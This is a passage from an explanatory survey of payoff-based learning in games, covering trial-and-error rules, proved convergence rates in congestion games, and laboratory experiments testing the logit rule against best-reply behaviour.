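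The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is tiny. At ε = 1%, two discontent players settle with probability 63% if both choose B and 58% if both choose A. The long-run odds in favour of B-B grow only like ε^−0.02 as ε shrinks, so odds of ten to one require an ε of about 10⁻⁵⁰. The numbers 0.10 and 0.12 depend on how steeply the chance of settling rises with payoff, but even the steepest rise that the theorem allows in this game requires an ε of about 10⁻⁸ for the same odds, and players then take roughly 10¹⁶ rounds to leave an equilibrium.

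If an interdependent game has no pure equilibrium, the rule selects the profile that maximises the total payoff minus w times the largest gain any player could get by switching alone, where w depends on how the two probabilities are set. In another of the paper's examples, the profile A-A has a total payoff of 60 and a largest gain of 10, B-A has 47 and 6, and B-B has 30 and 3. The rule selects A-A if w is below 3.25, B-A if w is between 3.25 and about 5.7, and B-B if w is higher.

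Marden, Young and Pao (2011) do not require the outcome to be an equilibrium. Their players have only two moods, content and discontent, and the rule favours the profile with the highest total payoff. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Pradelski and Young's rule selects mutual defection, the only equilibrium, while the rule of Marden, Young and Pao selects mutual cooperation.

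| Rule | Games it covers | Where play spends nearly all its time when ε is small |
|---|---|---|
| Safe experimentation | Common payoff | A profile with the highest payoff |
| Simple experimentation | Weakly acyclic under better replies | Pure equilibria |
| Young | Two players, or interdependent, with a pure equilibrium | Pure equilibria |
| Pradelski and Young | Interdependent | Pure equilibria with the highest total payoff, or a compromise if there are none |
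| Marden, Young and Pao | Interdependent | Profiles with the highest total payoff |

The road network above is not interdependent, because a driver who uses only the two fixed-delay links and the middle one has a total delay of 2 whatever the others do. The simple rule still works there because every congestion game is weakly acyclic.

Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, reduce needless experimentation in such rules when players know the highest possible payoff. Players who already receive it stop experimenting. If some profile gives everyone the highest payoff, play reaches such a profile with probability one and stays there, which none of the original trial-and-error rules can guarantee. When payoffs are random, players repeat each action for a fixed number of rounds and round their average payoff, so that small fluctuations don't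 change anyone's mood. Taupin and colleagues also show that letting ε fall slowly enough gives a stronger form of convergence than keeping it fixed.

### Proved rates

Marden and colleagues did not establish how fast their rules reach equilibrium. The 2021 survey *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* still calls the performance of trial-and-error rules unclear, because their Markov chains are hard to analyse. For radio transmitters choosing power levels, *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) uses a simplified chain to bound the expected time to equilibrium. As with the hunters, play spends less time at equilibrium when ε is larger.

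Payoff-based rules are uncoupled, so the exponential lower bounds from communication complexity apply to them in general games. Congestion games are easier because a short list of delays determines all payoffs, and computer scientists have proved bounds for them that grow only polynomially. They distinguish bandit feedback, where a driver learns only the total delay of the trip, from semi-bandit feedback, where the driver learns the delay on each road used.

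In the rules behind these bounds, each driver chooses every road with some probability and gradually shifts probability towards roads that seem quicker. To estimate delays without bias, the driver divides each observed delay by the probability of having used the road. If a driver takes a road 10% of the time and its delay is 5 minutes, the driver records 50 for it in rounds on that road and 0 in other rounds, which averages to 5. The estimate becomes very erratic when the probability is close to zero, so the rules keep every road's probability above a minimum.

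*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) compares how many rounds n players with m resources need until no player can expect to gain more than g by switching. The last column omits constant factors.

| Method | What players see | Bound on rounds | With n = m = 10 and g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe with exploration (2022) | Total delay | n¹¹·m¹²/g⁶ | 10²⁹ |
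| Gradient steps (2023) | Delay on each road used | n⁶·m⁷/g⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Dadi and colleagues | Total delay | n¹³·⁵·m⁹/g⁵ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Dadi and colleagues give the power of m in their bound as 9 in one place and 13 in another. Using 13 would raise the last figure to about 3 × 10³¹. Either way, the bounds are useful for showing how the time grows, not for predicting it. They also cover only the average over all rounds, so play may be far from equilibrium in any particular round.

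*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) proves that if all drivers can choose from the same routes and every extra user lengthens a road's delay, then in every round t no driver can expect to gain more than a constant times t^(−1/3) by switching. Halving this bound takes eight times as many rounds. The earlier bounds for averages shrink only like t^(−1/5), so halving them takes 32 times as many.

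The drivers reach this rate by adding to the delays a penalty that pulls everyone's probabilities towards the group's average. To estimate this average, they must see how many cars are on the roads they use and know how many drivers there are. The penalty is zero when everyone uses the same probabilities, so it doesn't change the equilibrium where they do.

That equilibrium can be poor. If two drivers choose between two identical roads whose delay equals the number of users, each ends up choosing a road by a coin toss and expects a delay of 1.5. Under the simple experimentation rule, they would soon take separate roads, with a delay of 1 each. The penalty can also hurt a driver whose opponent doesn't follow the same rule. If the other driver always takes the first road, a driver using a penalty weight of 2 ends up joining them half the time instead of always taking the empty road.

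*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), which studies games that only nearly have a potential, extends bounds of this kind to cases where the state of the resources changes over time.

Players could learn faster if they also saw their opponent's actions. For two-player zero-sum games, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that actual play approaches equilibrium at a best possible rate of t^(−1/3) in expectation when players see only their own payoffs. With the extra information, the rate improves to t^(−1/2), so halving the distance to equilibrium takes four times as many rounds instead of eight.

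## What people do in laboratory games

Economists and sociologists have tested the three rules by paying people to play repeated games. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they can check whether each choice was a best reply to the previous round. Most of these games have only two actions, so a better reply is always a best reply. The remaining question is whether people ever depart from best replies and, if so, whether they do it at a constant rate or less often when they would lose more money, as the logit rule implies.

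### Two colours on a ring

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, and Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, analyse the same two experiments, in which 260 students in Zurich played in groups of 20 for 150 rounds. Each player had four neighbours on a virtual ring. Every round, all players chose red or blue at the same time. A player earned one point for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Every second player also earned a bonus P for choosing blue, and the others earned it for choosing red. After each round players saw their neighbours' last choices, but they did not know the neighbours' payoffs, the shape of the network or the number of rounds.

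Mäs and Nax find that players chose a best reply to what their neighbours had just done in 96% of cases. Departures were rarer when they meant a larger loss, which a constant error rate would not produce. Mäs and Helbing estimate β at 1.5 per point. At that value, a player following the logit rule departs in 18% of choices when the loss from departing is one point, in 1.1% when it is three and in 0.06% when it is five.

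These few departures decided where some groups ended up. In the first experiment each player was linked to the two nearest players on either side, so two neighbours preferred the same colour and two preferred the other. If P is 1 and everyone starts with their preferred colour, each player gets 3 and would get 2 by switching, so best-reply players never move. Yet all three groups quickly settled on a single colour and kept it to the end. Departing from the starting pattern loses a player only one point, so at β = 1.5 a group of 20 makes three or four departures a round, and two can be enough to start a cascade around the ring. When P was 3, departing lost a player three points, a few departures could not spread, and all three groups kept both colours for 150 rounds. Logit simulations with β = 1.5 predicted both outcomes, and best reply predicted only the second.

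### How to estimate β from choices

If people depart from the better of two actions in a share p of choices, and departing costs d, the logit formula gives

β = log[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d.

If players depart from their best reply 18% of the time when doing so loses them one point, then β = 1.5. When the data contain losses of several sizes, researchers usually choose the β that makes all the observed choices most likely.

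If every departure from the best reply in the data loses the player the same number of points, this procedure always finds a β that fits perfectly, and a constant error rate fits equally well. The data can refute the logit rule only if the same β has to explain departures with several different losses. In the Zurich games, the losses were 1, 3, 5 and 7 points.

The estimate of β also depends on the unit of payoff. In Zurich, a point was worth two Swiss francs in the three rounds that the computer drew for payment, so an estimate of 1.5 per point is 0.75 per franc. Comparing a β of 1.5 in one experiment with a β of 2.5 in another means little unless the units are converted. Even then, players may treat a franc they have a one-in-fifty chance of receiving differently from a certain one.

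### Departures that repeat

*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) reaches a different conclusion about costs. In the experiment, 240 students in Hong Kong played in populations of 20 for 200 rounds. Each player chose a or b and received the average payoff from meeting the other 19. Players earned something only from people who had made the same choice. Members of group A earned more by matching on a, and members of group B by matching on b. The three versions of the game differed in the sizes of groups A and B and the strength of these preferences. Players knew the payoff rules, and after each round they saw their own payoff and how many people had chosen each action.

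About 92% of choices were best replies. The other choices were frequent enough to move play away from strict equilibria, and in every session play moved between the regions around different equilibria at least five times.

Under the logit rule, players should depart from the best reply less often when it pays more, and more often when the other action pays more. Lim and Neary tested both effects in a regression, and none of the 12 sessions showed both with the predicted sign and statistical significance. In the pooled data, departures became rarer as the best reply's payoff rose but did not depend on the other action's payoff. A constant error rate does not fit that pattern either.

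The regression cannot easily separate the effects of the two payoffs, however. In one version, each additional person who chooses a raises a group A player's payoff from a by 3 points and lowers the payoff from b by about 2.3. As long as the same action is best, either payoff determines the other exactly. The regression can separate their effects only by comparing different groups or situations with different best actions, and these may differ in other ways too. It is therefore weaker evidence against logit than one would expect from the number of sessions.

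Lim and Neary also find that when people departed from the best reply, they mostly did so towards the action their own group preferred. In the same version, when a was the best reply, group B players departed from it in 21% of choices and group A players in 2%. Logit also predicts a difference in this direction, because if everyone is on a, a group B player loses 33 points by leaving and a group A player loses 57.

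Players tended to depart repeatedly, which is harder to reconcile with logit. Players who had just departed did so again in 46% to 56% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 3% to 4% for players who had just made a best reply. If all members of a group departed equally often, at the rates of 21% and 2%, a departure would follow another only about 19% of the time. Departures also became less common over the 200 rounds, and some players said in exit surveys that they had departed on purpose to show they were unhappy with the current outcome.

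Mäs and Nax, by contrast, find little evidence that departures cluster in time. The difference may arise because players in Hong Kong knew that others in their group shared their preference and might follow, while players in Zurich did not know what anyone else was paid.

Lim and Neary's groups eventually settled on b in the first version of the game and on a in the other two. A constant error rate predicts the observed outcome in all three versions, while logit predicts it in only the first two. But these predictions assume vanishing noise and unlimited time, so 200 rounds with departure rates of 6% to 11% are only a weak test of them.

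### One curve from many kinds of people

A group can match the logit curve even if none of its members follows the logit rule. Suppose 100 people would each lose one point by departing from the best reply, and 18 of them depart in every round. Each person may be departing 18% of the time, or the same 18 people may depart every time because they like the other colour. Both cases give the same share of departures and the same estimated β. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow individuals over time, as Lim and Neary did. Fixed private tastes with the right distribution reproduce the logit formula exactly, as in the case of people choosing a new standard.

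Estimating one β for everyone causes another problem when players differ in precision, for example when half have a β of 0.5 and half a β of 3.

| Cost of departing | Departures at β = 0.5 | Departures at β = 3 | Average | β estimated from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 4.7% | 21.2% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 0.01% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 7.6% | almost 0 | 3.8% | 0.65 |

At high costs, nearly all departures come from the noisy half of the players, so the estimate of β falls towards 0.5. A β estimated at low costs would then predict far too few departures at high costs. Mäs and Nax find evidence of individual differences, so the pooled estimate of 1.5 may not describe any particular player.

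A good fit also doesn't show where the noise comes from. Friedman (2022) shows in *Stochastic Equilibria* that a model in which players choose exact best replies to noisy beliefs about their opponents can make predictions similar to those of a model in which players choose noisily. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* estimates that small errors in computing the value of the options make up about half of the noise in its experiment.

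*Airdrop Games* (2025) notes the objection by critics of logit models that a free parameter can fit many kinds of behaviour. A tougher test is to estimate the parameter in one game and use it to predict play in another. *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* does this with minimum-effort games, in which players benefit from the lowest effort anyone makes and pay for their own. Suppose two players each choose effort 1 or 2, and each unit of effort costs c, where c is between 0 and 1. A player loses 1 − c by dropping alone from 2 to 1, and c by rising alone from 1 to 2. Matching the other player is the best reply for any such c, but logit players settle on high effort only if c is below one-half. In the experiment, higher costs did reduce effort, and a model with a single noise parameter matched average behaviour in the final rounds.

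Other evidence contradicts the logit prediction about which equilibrium players reach. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012) find that experienced players settle on the higher-payoff equilibrium even when the other one is risk dominant. Precise logit players would end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the stag hunt means hunting hare.

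### Hawks and doves

Another way to check whether one value of β is enough is to estimate it from where a group settles instead of from single choices. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk-Dove Game*, use an experiment with 144 people in Düsseldorf. A hawk gets 15 against a dove and 0 against another hawk. A dove gets 3 against a hawk and 9 against another dove. Each player belonged to one of two groups of 12, could switch between hawk and dove at any moment, and saw the state of play in real time. Players earned money continuously against a weighted average of both groups' behaviour, and the experimenters varied the other group's weight between 0 and 1. Play lasted 210 seconds at each weight.

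When players mostly face their own group, the two actions give equal payoffs if two-thirds of players are hawks. Logit players cannot settle at that share, because with equal payoffs they would choose hawk only half the time. Their share of hawks must lie between one-half and two-thirds. In the last 60 seconds the share averaged 58.3%, and the average was between 55% and 60% in every session.

At a weight of 0.6, without noise, one group should become all hawks and the other one-sixth hawks, a gap of 0.83 in the share of hawks. The observed gap averaged 0.29. Logit predicts a gap smaller than 0.83 because noise weakens the pull towards opposite roles.

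Both results go in the direction that logit predicts, but they need different values of β. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez fitted β to the observed shares at all six weights and found values from 0.85 to 3.21 in the six sessions and 2.51 for all sessions together. Even at 0.85, logit players would settle at 61% hawks when they mostly face their own group, more than in any session. A share of 58.3% requires a β of about 0.45. At that value the two groups should never take different roles, even if they face only each other. But in an earlier experiment, reported in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) found that the groups clearly do start to take different roles.

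Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez stress that their two main tests do not depend on the estimate of β. The tests show that play departs from exact best reply in the predicted direction, but rules other than logit could also produce the lower share of hawks. When 58.3% of players are hawks, a hawk earns only about 0.75 more than a dove, so players who started with random actions and ignored gains smaller than that would stop at the same share.

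### Habit, imitation and foresight

A high rate of best replies does not show that players compare payoffs. Once a group has settled on one colour, anyone who repeats their last choice out of habit is also making a best reply. If a group settles after 20 of 150 rounds, habit accounts for most of its best replies.

Copying the majority is just as hard to distinguish from best reply in these games. On the Zurich ring with a bonus of 1, the two rules give the same choice unless a player's four neighbours are evenly split. With a bonus of 3, they differ only when exactly one neighbour has the player's preferred colour. In the first version of the Hong Kong game, they give a group A player the same choice for 19 of the 20 possible numbers of people choosing a.

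The experimenters also encouraged best replies. Mäs and Helbing showed players what they needed for a best reply and withheld what they would need to imitate successful players or plan ahead. Lim and Neary say that their 10-second limit on choices probably had a similar effect. Imitation can explain behaviour better outside such designs. Mohlin, Östling and Wang argue in *Learning by Imitation in Games* (2015) that a simple model of imitation explains how a large population learned an unfamiliar game in the field, while standard models of belief-based and reinforcement learning do not.

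A player with foresight behaves like a best replier as long as they expect others to repeat their choices. The second Zurich experiment shows what happens when others do not. Each player's four neighbours all preferred the other colour. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, nobody matches and each would gain by switching alone, but they all switch at once and still do not match. With a bonus of 1, both best reply and logit with β = 1.5 predict that the colours will keep alternating for all 150 rounds.

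All three groups with that bonus quickly settled on one colour instead. With a bonus of 3, the alternation was again very short, and the four groups reached a common colour much faster than the logit simulations did. Mäs and Helbing had expected this because players could see that their neighbours were not repeating their choices. Best reply matched 96% of individual choices across the two experiments but predicted the wrong outcome for these groups.

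### Seeing only one's own payoff

Players had far less information in *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016). Each of 236 people made 80 decisions, in four series of 20 rounds. In every round a player received 40 coins and could put any number of them into a common fund, which multiplied the total and shared it equally among a group of four. The groups changed randomly each round. In some series each coin contributed returned 0.4 coins to the player who contributed it, so contributing nothing was always best. In others it returned 1.6, so contributing all 40 was always best.

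In the "black box" condition, players did not know they were in a game. They put coins into a box and saw only what came back. According to the instructions, the box converted the coins by a formula with a random component. In the other conditions, players knew the rules and saw their group's contributions. In one of these, they also saw the other members' payoffs.

Black-box players responded differently depending on whether their payoff had fallen, much as the experimentation rules assume. They repeated their contribution 23% of the time after a fall and 33% of the time after their payoff stayed level or rose. When they changed their contribution, they moved it by an average of 11.4 coins after a fall and 9.2 otherwise. After trying a new amount, they returned to the old one in 21% of cases if their payoff fell and 8% if it did not.

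These are averages over people who changed their contribution in about two-thirds of rounds even after good news. The theorems about experimentation rules guarantee that play stays at an equilibrium nearly all the time only if players hardly ever experiment, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

More information changed how much people contributed, but the asymmetries remained. Someone who knew the rules and made best replies would have contributed 0 coins from the start with the low return and 40 with the high return. With the low return, contributions started close to random and fell gradually to little or nothing over the 20 rounds. With the high return, some players learned to contribute everything and others did not, and convergence was slowest in the black box.

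The high return is harder to learn from because the other three players' contributions affect a player's payoff more. In both cases, moving 10 coins in the right direction gains a player 6 coins. But by a rough calculation, if the others contribute at random, their contributions make the payoff vary with a standard deviation of about 8 coins at the low return and 33 at the high one. A black-box player can easily mistake this variation for the effect of their own choice. Nax and colleagues suggest that such variability may have slowed learning.

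Players who can see the others' payoffs can copy the highest earner, but this is not always a best reply. With the high return, someone who keeps all 40 coins loses 24 by doing so, but still earns 40 more than a group member who contributes everything. Players who copy the highest earner will therefore stop contributing, although contributing pays more. With the low return, copying the highest earner and making a best reply both lead to zero contributions. This fits what Nax and colleagues observed. With the low return, players contributed less when they saw each other's payoffs, and with the high return, more information could reduce the number of players who chose the best action. Nax and colleagues mention concern about relative payoffs and failure to understand the game as possible reasons.
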